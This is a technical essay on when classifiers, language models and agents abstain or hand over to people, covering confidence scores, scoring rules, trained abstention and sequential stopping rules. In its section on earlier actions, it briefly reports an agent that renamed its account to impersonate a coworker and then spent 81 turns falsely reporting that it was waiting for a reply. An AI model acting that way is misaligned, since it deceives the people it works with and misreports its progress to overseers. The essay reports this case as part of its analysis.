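A coverage–risk curve for all cases can hide poor results in one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examines this with softmax-response classifiers on five datasets. It uses the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A threshold removes answers with margins close to zero, both right and wrong. Whether this helps a group depends on how many of its right and wrong answers remain.

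Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different means. The system answers when the size of the margin is at least the threshold.

| Group | Mean margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Accuracy at threshold 2 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84% | 96% | 99% | 52% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 77% | 33% |
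| C | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 23% | 33% |

If the groups are the same size, a threshold of 1 raises overall accuracy from 61% to 70%, while accuracy in group C falls from 40% to 32%. For these curves, the ratio of right to wrong answers at confidence s is e^(2μs), where μ is the group's mean margin. The ratio rises with confidence if μ is positive and falls if μ is negative, so abstention lowers a group's accuracy exactly when that accuracy starts below 50%. With other margin distributions, a group with mostly right answers could also lose accuracy at a high threshold if it has a few extremely confident errors.

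The accuracy gap between groups can widen even when accuracy improves for every group. The gap between groups A and B grows from 24 percentage points to 27 at a threshold of 1, then shrinks to 23 at a threshold of 2. Group B also receives fewer answers than group A, so its members depend more on the fallback.

A misleading cue can push a classifier's accuracy on a yes-or-no question below 50%. Suppose a model has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. It will confidently miss the condition in patients who have no drain yet, and these patients need the diagnosis most. If this group's margins looked like those of group C, a separate threshold would not help, because every threshold above zero would lower accuracy further. The designer would have to improve the classifier for these patients or send all of them to a doctor.

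### From test sets to use

Test-set results don't count what happens to an image after the system abstains. On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet made 15 fewer errors than softmax response, but both methods abstained on 2,000 images. If a person labels those images and gets 2% of them wrong, that adds 40 errors. How accurately the withheld images are labeled could then matter more than which of the two methods is used.

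Tables of past decisions may also lack the cases that matter most. Pugnana and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants and passes doubtful ones to a banker. The bank usually finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so a test set built from its records contains few outcomes for the kinds of applicants the bank used to turn down. A coverage–risk curve from those records can look excellent but provide little evidence about whether the model should answer or abstain on such applicants.

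## Experiments on language models that may decline to answer

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and gives each one a probability. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can word the same answer in many ways. A model asked who wrote *Middlemarch* might give a probability of 0.5 to "George Eliot", 0.3 to "Mary Ann Evans" (her real name) and 0.2 to "Jane Austen". The right author then has a total probability of 0.8, but the most likely wording has only 0.5. Chow's rule requires the total, which does not appear anywhere in the output.

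A language model can also abstain by saying that it is unsure, without any threshold, which makes abstentions harder to count. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, had a second language model grade each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Under their rules, a reply that names one of a person's two children and admits uncertainty about the other is an abstention, while a reply that offers several possible pairs of names is incorrect. The grader agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 replies, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements it failed to mark a right answer as correct. The selective risks in the study may therefore be several percentage points too high. Comparisons between systems are more reliable, because the grader made this mistake about equally often for each kind of model tested.

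### Confidence scores for text

Token probability is the score that requires the least computation. Zhang and colleagues average the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, because multiplying the probabilities would lower the score with each added token. Another score, P(True), requires a second prompt containing the model's own answer and a question about whether it is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

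Semantic entropy measures agreement among repeated samples. The system draws, say, ten more answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. If a share p_c of the samples falls in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c.

Suppose the ten samples are five of "George Eliot", three of "Mary Ann Evans" and two of "Jane Austen". Grouped by meaning, they split eight to two, and the entropy H is 0.50. Counting each wording separately would give 1.03 and make the model look less certain. H is 0 if all ten samples agree and 2.3 if they all differ. The system abstains when H is too high. This score cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, since ten copies of the same misconception have an entropy of 0.

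A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing, to predict whether an answer is right. Once trained, it adds almost no computation, but the designer needs access to the activations and a set of answers labeled right or wrong.

Stated confidence only requires asking the model how sure it is, so it works with hosted models whose probabilities are hidden, but it seems to be a weak score. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models on multiple-choice questions without letting them reason first. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option. On one of the tests, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so a threshold could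 barely separate them.

Zhang and colleagues compared the other scores on three models with seven or eight billion parameters each and three sets of factual questions. The table shows the average share of withheld answers that were wrong when the system answered about 56% of questions. The figure for random abstention is the models' overall error rate, calculated from the published risks.

| Score | Extra work per question | Withheld answers that were wrong |
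|---|---|---|
| None (random abstention) | None | 55% |
| Token probability | None | 59% |
| P(True) | One short prompt | 75% |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers, compared for meaning | 85% |

The probe gave about the same selective risk as semantic entropy. Token probability was barely better than chance here, although it did reasonably well in Kumaran's tests. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues let the models reason before answering. Once a model has written out an argument for "Jane Austen", the name is almost certain to follow, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether the argument was sound.

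### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

On most tests of language models, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a guess never does worse than an abstention. Because errors and abstentions score the same, the best confidence threshold under Chow's rule is zero. OpenAI, in *Why language models hallucinate*, objects that most leaderboards rank models by accuracy even though errors are worse than abstentions. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, object that standard tests require an answer and ignore how much risk a user would accept.

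A test can remove this incentive by deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −k, Chow's rule is to answer when p ≥ k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when it is at least t confident, the test should therefore set

k = t / (1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. If a model has exactly a 75% chance of being right, its expected gain from answering is 0.75 points and its expected loss is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so answering and abstaining are equally good. The equivalent abstention cost is c = 1 − t, or 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

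OpenAI illustrates the problem with SimpleQA results for two 2025 models, o4-mini and a small version of GPT-5. SimpleQA is a set of roughly 4,000 short factual questions. The published rates of right answers, errors and abstentions are enough to calculate the other rows.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Coverage | 99% | 48% |
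| Selective risk | 76% | 54% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, t = 0.25 | −1 | 13 |
| Points per 100 questions, t = 0.75 | −201 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, but the GPT-5 model scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. Per hundred questions, the GPT-5 model abstained on 51 more, and gave 49 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones. If the two models had the same knowledge, this would be barely more than one extra abstention per error avoided, though some of the difference may come from the newer model answering better. When the GPT-5 model does answer, it is still wrong more often than right. With a penalty of 3 points per error, a program that always replied "I don't know" would outscore both models, though that comparison is a little unfair because neither model was told about a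 penalty.

More reasoning doesn't reliably produce more abstention. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise when it does not know an answer, but o4-mini, also a reasoning model, almost never abstained. The scoring used in training could matter more than reasoning, although these comparisons can't separate their effects.

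### Trained abstention against a threshold

A developer could also build the penalty for wrong answers into training. TruthRL, one of three methods in the study by Zhang and colleagues, does this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, so answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. UCPO uses the same three outcomes but recalculates the value of abstaining as training proceeds. R-Tuning trains a model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the original model got that question right. Zhang and colleagues count "I am unsure" as an abstention.

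A model trained this way gives a single point instead of a coverage–risk curve, so Zhang and colleagues compare it with another system whose confidence threshold is set to give the same coverage. If the trained model answers 727 of 1,000 questions, the threshold keeps the other system's 727 most confident answers.

They also train a model for accuracy alone, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then apply a confidence threshold to its answers. The table shows the average selective risk over nine combinations of model and dataset, using a probe's output as the confidence score. Coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

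| Method that sets the coverage | Trained to abstain | Threshold on the original model | Threshold on the accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold applied to the original model, which had received no extra training. TruthRL did better than that threshold, and Zhang and colleagues ask whether it did so by abstaining on the right questions or by answering better. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the improvement came from better answers. The original model was wrong on 398 questions per 1,000. A threshold on semantic entropy withheld 273 answers, 237 of them wrong, which left 161 errors among 727 answers, a risk of 22%. TruthRL also withheld 273, and the original model had been wrong on 235 of those, so abstention alone would have left 163 errors.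 But TruthRL answered a net 45 more of the remaining questions correctly, which reduced the errors to 118 and the risk to 16%.

On average, too, the original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer, compared with 84.6% of those rejected using semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage therefore came almost entirely from better answers, much as the advantage of abstention heads in image classifiers seems to have come from better classifiers. However, these figures are based on the original model's answers. The trained model might have correctly answered some of the questions it declined, which would make its abstentions less useful than the figures suggest.

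The accuracy-trained model beat TruthRL less clearly than it beat the other two methods. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that had different rewards for abstaining, its risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons and 1.5 percentage points lower on average. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where its risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower. The two approaches seem about equal in risk on small models and short factual questions. Training for accuracy also made some confidence scores worse, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, so the designer has to refit the probe afterwards.

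The clearer advantage of a threshold is that a developer can change coverage by moving it, without retraining the model. Changing the reward for abstaining and training again isn't a reliable way to do this. With a reward of r for abstaining, an ideal model would answer when its chance of being right is at least (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should therefore produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and coverage should fall as the reward rises. In eight of the nine combinations, the coverage of the three versions differed by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama on questions from PopQA, coverage rose instead, from 38% at the lowest reward to 46% at the highest.

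Adding a threshold to TruthRL can withhold more answers, but it cannot recover an answer to a question on which the model has already abstained.

### Right answers lost to self-questioning

Developers who use a hosted model often can't train it or read its activations, but they can change the prompt. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) prompts a model to list the facts it would need to answer a question and rate its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average confidence is at least 0.9, the system prompts the model to answer using the accepted facts. Otherwise it abstains. Şenol tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, with 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

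With an ordinary prompt to reason step by step, the models answered every question and got 13.1% wrong. Self-questioning reduced coverage to 87.6% and wrong answers to 8.9% of all questions. Selective risk fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, and both error rates fell for every model.

The system abstained on about 100 questions per model. On average, 68.7% of these abstentions withheld an answer the same model had got right with the ordinary prompt. With random abstention, the figure would have been about 87%, so the confidence scores did help identify errors. But right answers fell from 86.9% to 78.7% of all questions, and the system withheld about 2.9 answers for each error it avoided. This is worthwhile only if an error is at least 2.9 times as bad as an abstention.

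In a smaller test, with five models and 300 ordinary factual questions from Natural Questions, the system withheld far fewer answers per error avoided, about 1.2. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% of all questions with the ordinary prompt to 27.4% at 83% coverage, while right answers fell by only about 3 percentage points. An abstention rule has more errors to find when a model is wrong more often, so differences in this ratio between tests reflect the questions as much as the method.

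The TruthfulQA results call for caution because many of the remaining errors may come from the test itself, such as wrong labels, rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge. When Şenol asked for a direct answer, eight of the eleven models scored between 89.0% and 89.2%. These eight ranged from a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to GPT-5.5, and such different models would not normally score so similarly.

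The study also doesn't compare self-questioning at the same coverage with a score that needs less computation, such as P(True), which might withhold the same number of answers. Self-questioning takes three prompts per question, while the ordinary method takes one. Adjusting the threshold gives a designer little control over coverage for most of its range, because the confidence scores were concentrated near the top. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

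### Whether a model uses its own confidence

Self-questioning assumes that a language model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), a team at Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options.

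In Phase 1, GPT-4o had to choose an option for each of 1,000 questions and was right on 63.7%. The probability it gave to its chosen option, after temperature scaling, served as its confidence.

In Phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted these abstentions far better than did the question's difficulty, its subject, or how easily Wikipedia pages on that subject could be found. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and the abstention rate changed gradually on either side of that point.

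These abstentions reduced selective risk only from 36.3% to 30.9%. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave 23 fewer wrong answers and 34 fewer right answers than in Phase 1. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have removed about 21 wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence. If the scores of right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve, applying a threshold to a score with that AUROC would give a risk of about 6% at the same coverage, and even an AUROC of 0.75 would give about 18%. The prompt may partly explain the small reduction, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

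In Phase 3, the researchers tested whether changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains. They used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations can be inspected. They took the model's average activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, and subtracted the average on 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

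This shows that the direction controls abstention. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer, because they defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining. The direction could partly represent a tendency to choose the fifth option. Their estimate that 67% of the effect passed through confidence has the same problem, since their measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining.

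In Phase 4, the researchers told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but the models did not apply them literally. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. The original wording hardly affected Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A test that states a penalty of t/(1 − t) therefore also measures how well a model follows such an instruction. A designer who needs a particular threshold should probably apply it outside the model.

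Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token probability, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran's later paper examines this mismatch. Models first answered and stated their confidence, and were told only afterwards that they could withdraw the answer. In the four models that did not reason first, stated confidence predicted whether the model would keep its answer better than whether the answer was right, with an AUROC typically 0.13 to 0.20 higher. The typical difference for token probability was 0.02.

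A model that withdrew every answer below some stated confidence would show a similar gap, even if its stated confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability explained. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. The same mismatch appeared in four reasoning models.

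Training could make a model's stated confidence more useful. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, from MIT EECS, describes a method that rewards a model for giving calibrated confidence along with its answer. But a calibrated score can still rank answers badly, so designers should plot its coverage–risk curve on questions with known answers before using it to decide when a model abstains.

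## Why a rule for single predictions does not fit a sequence of actions

Abstaining on one photograph doesn't affect a classifier's next prediction, but an agent's actions change the situation in which it takes its next action. Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database in 50 steps. These decisions depend on one another, and handing over to a person after step 30, when half the records have moved, may be far worse than handing over after step 1. The agent would not account for this if it applied Chow's rule to each step separately, acting when it is confident enough in that step and handing over when it isn't.

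### Small rates over many steps

If each step of a 50-step task has an independent 1% chance of error, 1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5% of tasks contain at least one error. Abstentions accumulate in the same way. A classifier that abstains on 5% of its inputs still has a high coverage of 95%, but an agent that abstains on 5% of its steps interrupts 1 − 0.95^50 = 92.3% of these tasks.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat this calculation only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and errors can depend on one another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, also calls independence a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. Dependence can greatly change how many tasks are affected. A hundred tasks of 50 steps contain 5,000 steps, so an error rate of 1% means 50 errors. These affect about 40 tasks if they are independent,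 but at most ten if they come in runs of five.

Test results fall both above and below the baseline. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks four times as long, compared with a baseline of about 33%. All ten models averaged 76.3% on the short tasks and 50.5% on the longer ones, compared with a baseline of 34%.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the figure is about 60%. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that an abstention rule should depend on the state of the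 whole run as well as the next step.

### What earlier actions leave behind

A run can go wrong even when most of its steps look reasonable. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been sensible if Alex had received the question, so a score computed separately for each action might have stayed high until the end.

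Earlier actions also make the coverage–risk curve harder to measure. For a classifier, an evaluator can record every answer and its score once, then try any threshold on the recorded scores. This method still works for an agent if an abstention ends the run, because a stricter threshold only cuts the recorded run short. The method fails if a person takes over one step and then hands control back. The person may leave the agent in a situation that never occurred in the recorded run, so the evaluator has to run the task again.

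Calibration also becomes harder. Certifying a risk of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 independent cases without an error, but 300 steps from six 50-step tasks are not independent, because one easy task contributes 50 easy steps.

The value of the fallback also changes during the run. A person who takes over before the agent has touched any records can start afresh, while one who takes over after step 30 has to find out which records have moved. Stopping can itself do harm, for instance if neither database is usable in the meantime. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original error would have been enough in only 35 of them. A language model made these judgements, so the number is approximate. Still, a single penalty for abstaining, applied to the whole run, describes such tasks poorly.

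### Coverage and risk per step, per task and per hour

An evaluator can measure an agent's coverage and risk in different units:

- **Per step:** coverage is the share of steps that the agent takes itself, and selective risk is the share of those steps that are wrong.
- **Per task:** coverage is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without stopping or handing over, and selective risk is the share of those tasks that contain an error.
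- **Per hour of operation:** the number of interruptions takes the place of coverage, and the number of errors takes the place of risk.

Suppose that 95% of an agent's steps are routine and have a 0.2% chance of error, 3% are doubtful and have a 7% chance, and 2% are hard and have a 30% chance. The overall error rate is then 1% per step. The table is for an agent that takes 50 independent steps per task and 100 steps per hour, and that starts a new task after each abstention.

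| Agent abstains on | Step coverage | Step risk | Task coverage | Task risk | Interruptions per hour | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 39.5% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hard steps | 98% | 0.4% | 36.4% | 18.5% | 2 | 0.40 |
| Hard and doubtful steps | 95% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 9.5% | 5 | 0.19 |

The strictest setting looks excellent when measured per step, since it removes four-fifths of the risk while reducing coverage by 5%. But the agent finishes only one task in 13, and almost one in ten of the tasks it finishes contains an error.

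The number of abstentions per error avoided also depends on whether one counts steps or tasks. Abstaining on hard steps takes 3.3 abstentions for each wrong step avoided. Counted by task, the same rule abandons 64 of every 100 tasks and avoids 33 that would have contained an error, or 1.9 abandoned tasks for each flawed task avoided. A designer who wants to weigh abstentions against the harm of an error has to decide first whether to measure that harm per step or per task.

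The task columns change if a person takes only the difficult step, does it correctly and hands control back. At the strictest setting, every task is then finished, and 9.1% contain an error. The help rate, which is the share of steps or tasks in which the agent asks a person to step in, is now the better measure of the burden. At that setting, the agent asks for help in 5% of steps but 92% of tasks.

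Step figures also depend on what counts as a step. If the agent harmlessly opened a file after every real step, its step risk would fall from 1% to 0.5%, while its task risk would stay at 39.5%. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions, but Wang and colleagues count only two that changed anything outside the agent.

The number of interruptions per hour depends on how fast the agent works, even when the rates per step and per task stay the same. The strictest setting interrupts someone every 12 minutes at 100 steps an hour and every 72 seconds at 1,000 steps an hour, so no one could give careful attention to many agents working at the faster speed.

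### Risk per hour of human work

Researchers sometimes measure a task's length by how long a person would need to do it, rather than how long the agent takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes.

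Ord based this on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those tests, had a half-life of 59 minutes. With a constant failure rate, it would have an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, but METR estimated that it reached 80% at 15 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, finds that the task length for 80% success is four to six times shorter than for 50%, while Ord's model gives a ratio of 3.1. This suggests that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes a later article in which Ord accepts that conclusion.

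Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of all tasks and, on the other half, has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. It succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate falls from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second, although the rate within each task is constant.

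Running the same task repeatedly gives more information because it shows how much tasks differ from one another. In Zhao's analysis of five leading models in an older METR dataset, the failure rate appears to rise within a task. In a newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results need assumptions that the data can't test. This matters for abstention because a run that has gone well for hours deserves more trust if the failure rate falls within a task, and less if it rises.

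### The stopping rule

A rule for a sequence has to compare stopping now with everything that could happen later, including a later decision to stop. Give success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. Let s be the current state of the run, and let f(s) be the value of the fallback if the agent stops there. The value of continuing is

C(s) = E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the state after the next step and the average is over the states that could follow. At the end of the task, V is 1 or 0. Before that, the agent can take the better of its two options, so

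V(s) = max{f(s), C(s)}.

The best rule is to stop when C(s) is below f(s). A designer can calculate these values by working backwards from the last step. Just before that step, C(s) is the chance of success. Given V for those states, the same formula gives C and V one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

With only one step, C is the probability p that the answer is right. If abstaining has a loss of c, its value on this scale is 1 − c. The agent should therefore stop when p < 1 − c, which is Chow's rule.

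With more steps, C(s) is at least as high as the chance of success if the agent never stops, because never stopping is one of the available plans. The difference is the value of being able to stop later. Applying Chow's threshold to the chance of success leaves out this value, so it can make an agent stop too early but never too late.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, make a similar comparison for a system that recommends treatments, where a doctor may take over for one step at a time. Their method compares deferring now with deferring one step later, accounts for possible later deferrals, and applies a fixed penalty to each deferral. Because the patient's response is uncertain, the method calculates the probability that deferring now is better and defers if that probability exceeds a threshold. A method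 based only on the next outcome could let the system continue until the patient's condition is hard to reverse.

### A simpler rule and a lookup

C(s) is hard to estimate because it depends on what the agent will decide later. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a simpler rule for language models that reason step by step. They add an abstain action to the tokens that the model can write. Choosing it ends the text and earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1, which stands for the value of the fallback. A finished answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If A is the abstention rate and S the accuracy of the finished answers, the average reward is

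J = A·r + (1 − A)·S.

When r = 1 − c, maximising J is the same as minimising Chow's average cost. The simpler rule is to estimate the chance that the model will finish with a correct answer if it never abstains, and stop when this chance is below r.

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success, the fallback is worth 0.5, and one free lookup would reveal whether the task can succeed. The simpler rule compares 0.4 with 0.5 and stops, for a value of 0.5. If the agent looks first, it finishes the task in the 40% of cases where it can succeed and uses the fallback in the rest. This is worth

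0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

If the lookup gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, looking first would be worth 0.65, so the lookup would still be useful.

The answer changes if the next step is irreversible. Suppose the agent can find out whether the task will succeed only by deleting the old records, which cuts the value of the fallback to 0.1. Continuing is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from stopping immediately. Continuing is better only if the fallback is still worth more than 1/6 afterwards. The chance of success is 40% whether or not the step is reversible, so a threshold on that chance would give the same decision in both cases.

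### What Davidov and colleagues prove

The proofs assume that the system has access to the true chance of success at every point. Under this assumption, the simpler rule does at least as well as never abstaining, always abstaining, or deciding once whether to abstain before the model starts writing.

The simpler rule can earn less than a rule that decides once at a later position k, because it may stop before k on a run whose chance of success would have risen above r by then. Davidov and colleagues call the average gain lost in this way the expected recovery surplus, and prove that the simpler rule falls short by at most this amount. In the lookup example, a rule that decides after the lookup earns 0.7. The surplus is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the simpler rule earns exactly 0.2 less. The surplus is zero if runs whose chance of success falls below r never recover.

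The paper also states that the simpler rule meets an optimal-stopping condition much like the one above, under which the system stops only if continuing is worth less than r. The proof seems to contain a mistake. It sets the value after the next token to zero because the system has already stopped, but the condition concerns the value if the system continued. In the lookup example, the rule stops even though continuing is worth 0.7.

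By a separate theorem, the simpler rule is the best abstention rule if the underlying model is itself optimal. This is consistent with the example because the theorem does not cover lookups. Its proof defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens the model has written, and a lookup returns text that the model did not choose and could not predict. The proof also treats the reward as a fixed function of the state, so an optimal model always writes the best possible completion and its chance of success never changes along the way. The theorem covers very little for right-or-wrong answers, because an optimal model is certain to succeed on every prompt that has a right answer within its length limit, so the rule abstains at the very start or not at all.

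Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed r is a limitation and suggest letting r depend on the state. That would account for the irreversible step, but the simpler rule would still leave out the value of the lookup.

### Stopping in the middle of an answer

Davidov and colleagues trained a probe to estimate, after every token, the chance that the final answer would be correct. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini with school mathematics problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. In the alternatives, the decision whether to abstain came either before the model wrote anything or at a fixed position, which was 20 tokens in for the school problems and 100 for the competition problems.

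The table gives the accuracy of the finished answers on OlympiadBench when each system abstained on 90% of problems.

| | Qwen2.5 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 43% | 16% |
| Best method deciding before the answer | 69% | 34% |
| Best method deciding at a fixed position | 75% | 33% |
| Stopping at any token | 91% | 64% |

The models got 87% to 88% of GSM8K problems right without abstaining, and both reached 99% at the same abstention rate. Stopping at any token was also the most accurate method at every other abstention rate tested. On these problems, the simpler rule seems to lose little by stopping runs that would have recovered.

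The gain in accuracy comes at very low coverage. Of every 100 competition problems, Phi-3 with the probe answers ten and gets about six right, compared with 16 right when it attempts all 100. Qwen2.5 keeps about nine of its 43 right answers. The alternatives in the table also decide early, so they don't show how accurate the results would be with a check of the finished answer. Such a check would save no computation, whereas stopping midway at 90% abstention saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as deciding before answering.

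To reach a chosen abstention rate, Davidov and colleagues in effect ranked the runs by the lowest estimate in each run. This gives an ordinary coverage–risk curve. But the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to fall as a run gets longer, so a threshold that suits short answers may stop too many long ones.

A model solving a mathematics problem also leaves nothing half done when it stops. Agents that use tools face harder choices. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), the best of 17 models reached only 59.5% accuracy on paired tests of when to act and when not to.

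### Asking for help when a mistake is final

The stopping rule assumes that the designer can estimate the chance of success from past runs, including failed ones. An agent cannot learn this way from an irreversible mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can instead ask a mentor what to do.

In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action for that input and takes it. The payoff μ of a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent never observes these payoffs. Its chance of getting through all the rounds is their product, so its regret is

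R = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

The agent should end up almost as safe as the mentor, so R should approach zero as T grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks should approach zero too.

Avoiding catastrophe over a whole sequence of actions is a stricter goal than a low average error rate, because the probabilities of avoiding it at each step multiply. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds has an error rate of 1%. If each mistake independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent avoids catastrophe altogether with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

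Plaut and colleagues first prove that no method can meet both goals in general. For any method whose rate of asking approaches zero, there are situations in which its regret approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. For example, say inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is split into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000 and is at most 1 in 20,000. Learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times and has roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

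Both goals become achievable under the following conditions:

- **Similar inputs call for similar actions.** If the agent copies what the mentor would do for another input x′, the payoff at x changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.
- **The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.** The class may have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. In that case, the inputs must not concentrate too heavily in any small region. Alternatively, the class may have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows an adversary to choose the inputs.

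The impossibility example satisfies the first condition but not the second, because the number of independent sections grows with T.

Plaut and colleagues propose a method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. The method asks the mentor in a small, random share of rounds to keep these weights accurate. It also asks whenever the agent is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen for a similar input. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each mistake.

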